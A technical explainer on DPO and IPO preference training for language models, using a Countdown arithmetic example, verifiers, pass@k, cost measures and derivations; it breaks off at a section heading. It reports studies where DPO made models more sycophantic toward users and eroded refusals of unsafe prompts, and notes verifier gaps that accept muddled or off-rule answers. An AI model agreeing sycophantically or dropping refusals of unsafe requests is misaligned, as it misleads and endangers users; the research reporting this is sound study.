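# Direct preference optimisation and IPO: training language models on correctness and cost

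## What are these methods for, and what do they start from?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that had turned raw text predictors into assistants. IPO uses the same kind of data but changes the loss, the number that training minimises.

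People supplied the first comparisons. But a comparison only needs to rank one response above another, so when the task is arithmetic or code, a program can supply it by ranking correct responses above wrong ones. A trainer can also rank correct responses by how much computation they took to produce, since one may be ten times as long as another that reaches the same result.

DPO is still used, though less at the frontier than its early fame would suggest. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists several open model families from 2025 whose developers used DPO or a close variant, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Lambert says DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

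### The Countdown task and its verifier

The arithmetic puzzle Countdown illustrates the ideas. It comes from the numbers round of a television show, in which contestants combine six numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target between 101 and 999 (*The (Final) Countdown*, 2015). *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) used a smaller version for language models, with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. Sierra and Xie used three or four numbers in *Using, Learning, and Removing Tools*, a project report for a Stanford course. The prompt here is one of their examples: use 44, 19 and 35 once each to reach 98.

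Solving the puzzle takes a lot of searching, but checking an answer is easy. *ChainSearch* (2026) gives a formula for the number of ways to order the numbers, group them with parentheses and choose the operations. The formula gives 30,965,760 ways for six numbers and 192 for three. With 44, 19 and 35, only 12 of the 192 reach 98, and all 12 add the three numbers in a different order or grouping. Here are three responses that a model might give.

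| Response | Text | Value of the final expression |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct | 44 + 19 = 63, and 63 + 35 = 98. Answer: (44 + 19) + 35 | 98 |
| Long correct | 44 × 19 = 836, far too big. 44 × 35 = 1540, worse. 44 − 19 = 25, then 25 + 35 = 60, too small, and 25 × 35 = 875, too big. 35 − 19 = 16, and 16 + 44 = 60 again. Start over: 44 + 19 = 63, and 63 + 35 = 98. Answer: (44 + 19) + 35 | 98 |
| Short wrong | 44 + 35 = 79, and 79 − 19 = 98. Answer: (44 + 35) − 19 | 60 |

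The long one resembles the training text of *Stream of Search*, which writes out a search, including dead ends and backtracking. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a case with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, where two branches fail before 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10 succeed. Such transcripts grow fast, and *Stream of Search* reports that they can reach 60,000 tokens with five starting numbers.

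A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is correct. The Countdown verifier in the open-source training library Oumi takes the expression between the answer tags on the last line of the response, checks that it contains each given number exactly once, evaluates it, and compares the result with the target. A match scores 1, and a response without a readable answer scores 0. The trainer can set a small score for a well-formed but wrong answer, which is 0 by default.

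"Correct" therefore means "accepted by this verifier", which differs slightly from the ordinary meaning. The verifier ignores the reasoning, so a response with muddled working passes if its final expression is right. Oumi's prompt template allows each number to "only be used once", which a reader could take as permission to leave one out, but the verifier rejects answers that omit a number. Its character filter also accepts a doubled asterisk, so an expression containing a power can pass even though the prompt offers only the four basic operations.

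### The model as a policy

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. A language model is thus a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and researchers borrow a word from reinforcement learning for it: a policy, written π. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

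π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

These products become vanishingly small, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02. Each further token adds a term that is zero or negative. At an average of −0.105 per token (a probability of 0.9), a response of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −21 and one of 2,000 tokens has −210. The quantity that DPO and IPO work on therefore depends on length, which matters when the responses in a pair differ in length.

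Training a model on a task usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer collects good responses and adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of each token in them, leaving the prompt tokens out of the loss. Sierra and Xie did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Because SFT only trains the model to imitate good responses, it does not use the short wrong response in the table. If both correct responses are in the training set, SFT trains the model to imitate both, with no preference for the short one.

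### Preference pairs, rewards and the pull of the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. To learn from such pairs, RLHF assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

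P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

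The formula allows for disagreement, which is common among human judges. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A single score also oversimplifies what people like, because preferences change over time, depend on framing and can be circular, as *Lecture 8* of the same course as *Lecture 6* points out. None of these problems arise when a verifier ranks Countdown answers.

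A reward model is a network that estimates r. Its training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is small when the network scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. The next step is to find a policy whose responses earn high rewards. Left to itself that search goes wrong, because the reward model is only accurate on text like the text it has seen, and a policy can drift to strange responses that it overrates. So trainers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The policy then maximises

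average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. For one response, the log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model; the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. The number β sets the strength of the pull.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that shifts these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a KL divergence of 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The objective is the average reward minus β times this divergence, so it is 0.5 without the shift. With the shift, it rises to 0.86 if β = 0.1 but falls to 0.16 if β = 2. Besides the limits of the reward model, Rafailov and colleagues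 give a second reason for the penalty, which is that it preserves variety. Without it, a policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The full RLHF pipeline has three stages, which Ouyang and colleagues applied to GPT-3. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the resulting comparisons. Finally, the policy generated responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updated the policy under a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

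DPO and IPO keep the SFT stage and the comparisons, but they drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning stage, and train the policy directly on the pairs. This also removes the critic, another network that PPO needs to estimate how well a response is going (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The direct methods need only the policy and the reference model, and they generate no text during training. Their advantage shrinks when a verifier is available, because reinforcement learning can then do without a reward model too. RLOO, for example, then takes its scores straight from the verifier and uses no critic, though it still needs repeated sampling, which the direct methods avoid.

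### Measuring correctness: pass@k

Since a policy is a distribution, the same prompt can produce a correct response on one try and a wrong one on the next. The standard measure, pass@k, is the share of prompts for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Counting successes in exactly k samples gives a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random choice of k among them includes a correct one:

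pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over prompts

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Take five responses to the Countdown prompt, two of them correct. Then pass@1 is 0.4. Of the ten possible choices of two responses, three contain only wrong ones, so pass@2 is 0.7. If the test has a second prompt on which all five responses fail, the averages fall to 0.2 and 0.35. The estimate assumes independent samples, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, and so one cannot apply it to, say, the separate test cases of a single program.

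Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. After SFT, Sierra and Xie's small model solved 36 of 50 test prompts at least once in 16 tries, a pass@16 of 0.72, while its pass@1 in a later evaluation was 0.29. (With 50 prompts, each prompt changes pass@16 by 0.02.) For many prompts, the model could already produce a correct response but usually did not. Preference training can use these prompts because the model's own samples contain both a response to choose and one to reject.

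### Measuring cost

Cost here means the cost of producing a response, measured in tokens, tool calls, running time or money. These measures do not always rise and fall together. Tokens are the easiest to count, but researchers have to specify which tokens they count. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) includes hidden thinking tokens in its count of generated tokens. It prices all runs at the September 2026 list price of Qwen3.5-27B, so that the figures reflect how many tokens a method uses rather than how cheap its model is. At that price, a generated token costs eight times as much as an input token.

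A tool call is a request that the model sends to an outside program, such as a calculator or a search engine, and may take only a few tokens to write. But the model processes the whole conversation again on each further turn. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026), a test of agents on manufacturing tasks, the model Haiku processed 75,608 input tokens and generated 1,583. Running time also includes the wait for the tool and varies with hardware and load, so it is an unreliable basis for ranking responses.

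A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run. In *RealityBench* (2026), GLM-5.3 Flash had an output price of $0.50 per million tokens, a fifth of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, yet the full test cost $1.30 with GLM and $0.73 with Gemini. GLM generated an average of 1,460 thinking tokens per item, while Gemini generated none.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) combines correctness and cost in one measure, the expected cost of a correct answer. This is the price of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 0.2 cents and succeeds half the time, the expected cost of a correct answer is 0.4 cents. Halving the price of an attempt raises that cost to 0.5 cents if the success rate also falls to one in five.

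### Which pairs should a trainer make?

The three Countdown responses allow three sensible pairs. In the two correctness pairs, the short wrong response is rejected and either the short or the long correct response is chosen. In the cost pair, both responses are correct and the shorter one is chosen.

When a long correct response is preferred to a short wrong one, training on many such pairs may teach the model to write longer responses as well as to do arithmetic. The cost pair favours the shorter response but carries no information about mistakes, and ranking by length alone would put the short wrong response above the long correct one. Favouring short responses may also discourage useful searching. Trying products and differences was pointless for 44, 19 and 35, but six numbers allow some thirty million candidate expressions, and a model that has learned not to search may find no solution.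 DPO receives all three pairs in the same form, with no record of whether the chosen response ranked higher for being correct or for being short.

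## How does DPO turn preference pairs into a training loss?

RLHF fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then trains a policy to earn high rewards under a KL penalty. An exact formula gives the best policy for any reward under this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself.

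### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, both terms fit under a single average over responses y drawn from π:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), everything then fits into one logarithm:

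average of log [ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

This would be a KL divergence between π and the denominator if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one yet, because its values over all responses don't sum to 1. Call their sum Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all responses y

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

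and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales.

In the earlier example, a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, and each has a reference probability of 0.5. At β = 2, the better response gets a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the other gets a factor of 1, so the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. At β = 0.1, the better response's factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so it gets nearly all the probability. The earlier shift to 0.9 and 0.1 was too large for β = 2 and too small for β = 0.1.

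### The reward hidden in the policy

Nobody can compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 responses of just ten tokens. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is β times the log-ratio. The second, β log Z(x), is unknown but is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example at β = 2, the first term is 0.44 for the better response and −0.56 for the worse one, and the second term is 0.56 for both. Adding the two terms gives the original rewards, 1 and 0.

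The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so the unknown term cancels:

r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) = β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) = βh

where h is the margin. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is then σ(βh), and the DPO loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(βh)

which the trainer averages over all pairs. It is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward.

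Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be put into this form by subtracting a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The subtraction changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences and training reaches the optimum. The first condition becomes awkward when one response wins with certainty, which is the case that motivates IPO. The second is usually not met, because a real run on a finite set of pairs tends to stop well short of the optimum.

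The loss takes a few lines of code. For each pair, it uses four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a trainer can compute its two numbers in advance, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest, is

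∇L = −β × σ(−βh) × [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ]

Training steps move against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The factor σ(−βh) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong ordering when the policy is read as a reward model. A pair therefore has little effect on the next step if the policy already favours the chosen response by a wide margin.

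At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical. Every log-ratio is 0, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If β = 0.1 and training moves the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected response's to −3, the chosen response becomes about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is then 5, so βh = 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.378.

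| Margin h | βh at β = 0.1 | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At β = 0.5, a margin of 5 reduces the loss to 0.079 and the weight to 0.076. A larger β therefore makes the weight small while the policy is still close to the reference model, and DPO has no other mechanism to limit how far the policy moves.

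Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's without the weight, and found that the model can degenerate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight the push to lower a rejected response's probability never weakens.

### Why the chosen response can become less likely

If the log-ratios are −2 and −7 instead of +2 and −3, the margin is still 5, so the loss is still 0.474 and the weight is still 0.378. But the chosen response is now about seven times less likely than before training, and the rejected one about 1,100 times less likely. Other responses must have gained the lost probability, but the pair doesn't determine which ones.

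This does happen in training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that when Pythia-410M, a small open model, is trained on dialogue data, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses can both fall while the gap between them widens. The loss permits this, but that doesn't explain why it happens.

The chosen responses' log-ratios can fall during DPO partly because of how the reference model is usually prepared. *From r to Q* (2024) starts from the identity that the average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative once the policy differs from the reference model. In the two-response example, a policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has log-ratios of +0.59 and −1.61, and their average under the reference model is −0.51. Trainers often make the reference model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble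 its own output, and their log-ratios should fall on average too. In a test with Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen responses' log-ratios fell when SFT came first and stayed above zero when it did not. The identity averages over everything the reference model might generate, so it makes a fall likely, but not certain, for a finite set of chosen responses.

Another cause is similarity between the two responses in a pair, and the evidence for it is stronger. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement", and they reproduced it with just one prompt and single-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. That was harmless, because variants such as "yes" gained most. When they trained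 OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained included "Yes", which has the opposite meaning.

A model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by taking the dot product of that vector with another that summarises the text so far. A DPO step moves the summary vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. For example, suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, and the token vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0). A small step of size s in that direction changes the score of "No" by −s, of "Never" by −2s and of "Yes" by +s. The step raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

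For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors and test it on subsets of 512 pairs from a public dataset. The chosen responses' log-probability fell further as the score increased, and it rose on the pairs with the lowest scores. Similarity of wording did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often the longer one, as it always is in cost pairs when cost is measured in tokens.

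Their most worrying result came from training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from a model that already refused most of them, and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

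*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews other causes that researchers have proposed, including limited model capacity and interference between training examples. It also points out that this effect is risky in mathematics because few responses to a problem are correct, so probability that moves away from a correct response is likely to go to a wrong one.

### Adding a likelihood term

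The obvious remedy is to reward the policy for keeping the chosen response likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which is the SFT loss on the chosen response:

L = −log σ(βh) − α × log π(chosen | x) / (number of tokens in the chosen response)

α sets the strength of the new term. Suppose the chosen response has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −10 under the reference model. A log-ratio of +2 raises this to −8, and the NLL term at α = 1 is 8/40 = 0.2. A log-ratio of −2 lowers it to −12, and the term is 12/40 = 0.3. The two cases both had a loss of 0.474 under plain DPO, and now have losses of 0.674 and 0.774.

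Pang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Llama-2-70B-Chat. They built correctness pairs from answers sampled from the model. The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO, starting from the SFT model | 60.3% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% |

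DPO alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same correct responses, although DPO also had the wrong ones to learn from. The log-probabilities may explain why combining the two losses worked best. Plain DPO made the chosen responses less likely during training. SFT made them more likely, but the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose almost as much. Only the combined loss made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

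Before this experiment, two methods from the same period as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, had combined a ranking loss with a likelihood term, as Liu and colleagues describe. The open-source training library TRL now offers the combination as a setting, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with equal weights.

Adding the NLL term does not always help. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), plain DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment, while DPO with the NLL term scored only 4.25 and 8.45. Razin and colleagues found that the term stopped the loss of refusals, but that training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar raised the refusal rate further. Plausibly, the term helps when the chosen response is worth imitating. A correct solution to a word problem usually is, but a chat response that was only narrowly preferred may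 be mediocre.

### Low loss, wrong ranking

The margin compares the policy with the reference model, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen to 0.474 at a margin of 5, but the rejected response is still about three million times as likely as the chosen one. The chosen response becomes more likely only when the margin exceeds 20, where the loss is 0.127 and the weight has shrunk to 0.119.

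Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general rule that if the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). They also measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On the validation pairs of the AlpacaFarm dataset, four well-known 7-billion-parameter models, two of them trained with DPO, scored 40–42%. A policy that had fully optimised the objective would have scored 93–99% at typical values of β.

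Models trained with DPO often misrank even the pairs they trained on. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on human preferences about dialogue and tracked the model's rankings of 1,000 training pairs. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margins of pairs already in the right order.

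Length explains some of this. If a correct response has 2,000 tokens and a wrong one has 200, and each token lowers the log-probability by 0.105, the reference model gives the wrong response a log-probability 189 higher. At β = 0.1, the loss on that pair would have to fall to about six billionths before the model being trained gave the correct response the higher probability. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, and the four models then scored 53–54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

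Chen and colleagues are right not to treat ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, it rose with the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's responses to another model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. So there is little to gain from training until every pair is ranked correctly. Using a better reference model or sampling new pairs from the current policy seems a more promising way to deal with badly ranked pairs.

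### The experiments of 2023

None of these problems was prominent in the experiments that made DPO famous, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters and tasks without checkable answers. In the first task, GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier produced the preferences and was also the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could plot reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly, which suggests that PPO was failing to optimise the objective both methods share.

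The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

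For dialogue, the team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses in a public dataset of 170,000 conversations and then applied DPO. The resulting model's responses were better than the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4. The model roughly matched a method that needs far more computation, which samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO is weak because the team used a ready-made PPO model and could not get it to outperform the base model.

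These results showed that, on small models, a simple loss could compete with the PPO implementations of the time. They leave open how well DPO performs on tasks with checkable answers, such as the word problems on which Pang and colleagues later found plain DPO inadequate.

### DPO in 2026

Laboratories that still use DPO mostly place it between imitation and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable model. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows that order. *Limite 1B* (2026) first trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, then applies a short DPO run, and then uses reinforcement learning interleaved with brief SFT stages.

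*Thomson* (2026) gives DPO a larger role. Its developers start from an existing open-weight model and first use DPO to change the values it expresses. They then train it further on specialist text and run two more DPO stages, one for general preferences and one for tool use, to prepare it for reinforcement learning. They leave out a separate SFT stage at this point because they found that it makes models forget earlier abilities. DPO and reinforcement learning did the least damage of all the changes they tried, provided the preference data and training environments were good.

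Many preference pairs today involve no human judgement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model's response is assumed to be better, and nobody compares the two. The paper also reports that, as a side effect, the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agrees with users more than doubled in the DPO stage, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase.

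Some developers skip DPO when every training prompt has a checkable answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning on a verifier's scores. Lambert thinks DPO works best in recipes that use the output of many teacher models, and that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results.

OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models with DPO, with β between 0 and 2, and recommends SFT on the preferred responses first. *From r to Q* predicts that DPO will lower the probability of the chosen responses after this kind of SFT. OpenAI is now winding the service down. It no longer accepts new users, and existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027 at the latest.

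## What does IPO change, and when does the change matter?

When one response in a pair always wins, the DPO loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as the margin h grows, so no finite margin is ever large enough. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced this to the way RLHF and DPO turn preference probabilities into rewards, and proposed IPO as a remedy. IPO sets a target for the margin and penalises the policy for missing it on either side:

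L = (h − 1/(2τ))²

Here τ is the strength of the pull towards the reference model, like β in DPO.

### A general objective

Azar and colleagues start from preference probabilities instead of rewards. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′, and let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison. The general objective, ΨPO, is to find the policy that maximises

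average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy and y′ from μ. Ψ (the Greek letter psi) can be any function that never decreases. The policy earns a score for beating the responses in μ, and Ψ determines how the score depends on the chance of winning.

One choice of Ψ is the logit, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the inverse of the logistic function σ. Under the Bradley-Terry model p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), so the score is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. This gives the RLHF objective, whose optimal policy is also the optimum of DPO.

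The logit stretches both ends of the probability scale. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 91%, and at 100% the score is infinite.

### Why certainty cancels the KL penalty

Suppose two responses each have a reference probability of 0.5, and every judge prefers the first. The Bradley-Terry model gives a preference probability of 1 only when the reward gap is infinite. Moving all the probability to the first response incurs a KL penalty of β × log 2, which is about 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 7 at β = 10. Since the reward gain is infinite, the best policy never gives the second response, whatever the value of β.

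People rarely agree unanimously on which response is better, but a small sample of judges often does. If 80% of people prefer one response, three randomly chosen judges will all prefer it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Many datasets record only one judgement per pair, so every preference looks certain. Chen and colleagues point out that one person's vote is not the same as a unanimous preference, but DPO receives both in the same form.

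Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward model doesn't fit the data perfectly. Trainers regularise the reward model, which keeps the reward gaps finite and lets the KL penalty hold the policy close to the reference policy. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection. Otherwise the two methods match more widely than the original derivation of DPO suggests. Azar and colleagues prove that they have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, provided that some finite reward fits the preferences best, which is not the case when preferences are unanimous.

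### Deriving the squared loss

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. A response's score is then its win rate w(y), the average probability that it beats a response from μ. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so no reward gap can be infinite.

With w as the reward, the formula for the best policy from the derivation of DPO applies unchanged. Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from another removes the unknown Z(x) and leaves

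h*(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ

where h* is the best policy's margin of y over y′. A trainer could minimise the squared difference between the policy's margin and this target if anyone knew the win rates. The data contain only labels, so Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with a label I, which is 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost:

average of (h(y, y′) − I/τ)²

For a single pair this is the wrong target, because the chance that y beats y′ is generally not w(y) − w(y′). But the margin is the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y′, and both responses come from the same distribution μ, so when we average the loss over all comparisons, the labels affect each response's log-ratio only through its overall win rate. The two losses therefore differ by a constant, and the same policy minimises both.

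Each recorded comparison supplies two terms. In one order the chosen response comes first, the margin is h and the label is 1. In the other order the margin is −h and the label is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½ [(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The first term is smallest when the margin is 1/τ and the second when it is 0, so their sum is smallest halfway between, at 1/(2τ). Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss.

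At τ = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. A training step raises a margin of 0 and lowers a margin of 20, with a gradient proportional to the margin's distance from 5. DPO would still push the margin of 20 upwards, though weakly.

### How far each loss moves a pair

With only two possible responses, the difference between their win rates is p − ½, no matter how often μ produces each. IPO's best margin is therefore (p − ½)/τ. DPO's is log(p/(1 − p))/β, which follows from Chen and colleagues' formula for the best ratio of probabilities. The table compares the two margins at β = τ = 0.1.

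| Probability that the chosen response wins | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 5 |

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and 80% of judges prefer the first, then at β = 0.1 DPO's optimum makes the first about a million times as likely as the second, while IPO's makes it about 20 times as likely. A trainer therefore can't reuse a β chosen for one method with the other. To match IPO's result on this pair, a log-ratio margin of 3, DPO would need β = 0.46.

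Correctness pairs belong in the last row. A correct Countdown answer beats a wrong one every time the verifier compares them, so the certainty is real and not the result of having too few judges. RLHF with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong responses still has a finite best margin, 1/β, because it weighs accuracy against drift from the reference model. DPO's optimum has an infinite margin, so it does not provide that balance, though it could be defended on the grounds that a model should never give the wrong answer.

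IPO does preserve the balance. If a tie between two correct or two wrong responses counts as half a win, a correct response's win rate is exactly ½ higher than a wrong one's, whatever the share of correct responses in μ. IPO at strength τ therefore has the same best policy as reinforcement learning on the verifier's score with β = 2τ. In theory, this is the strongest reason to prefer IPO for correctness pairs, though real runs tend to stop before reaching either optimum.

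### The bandit experiments

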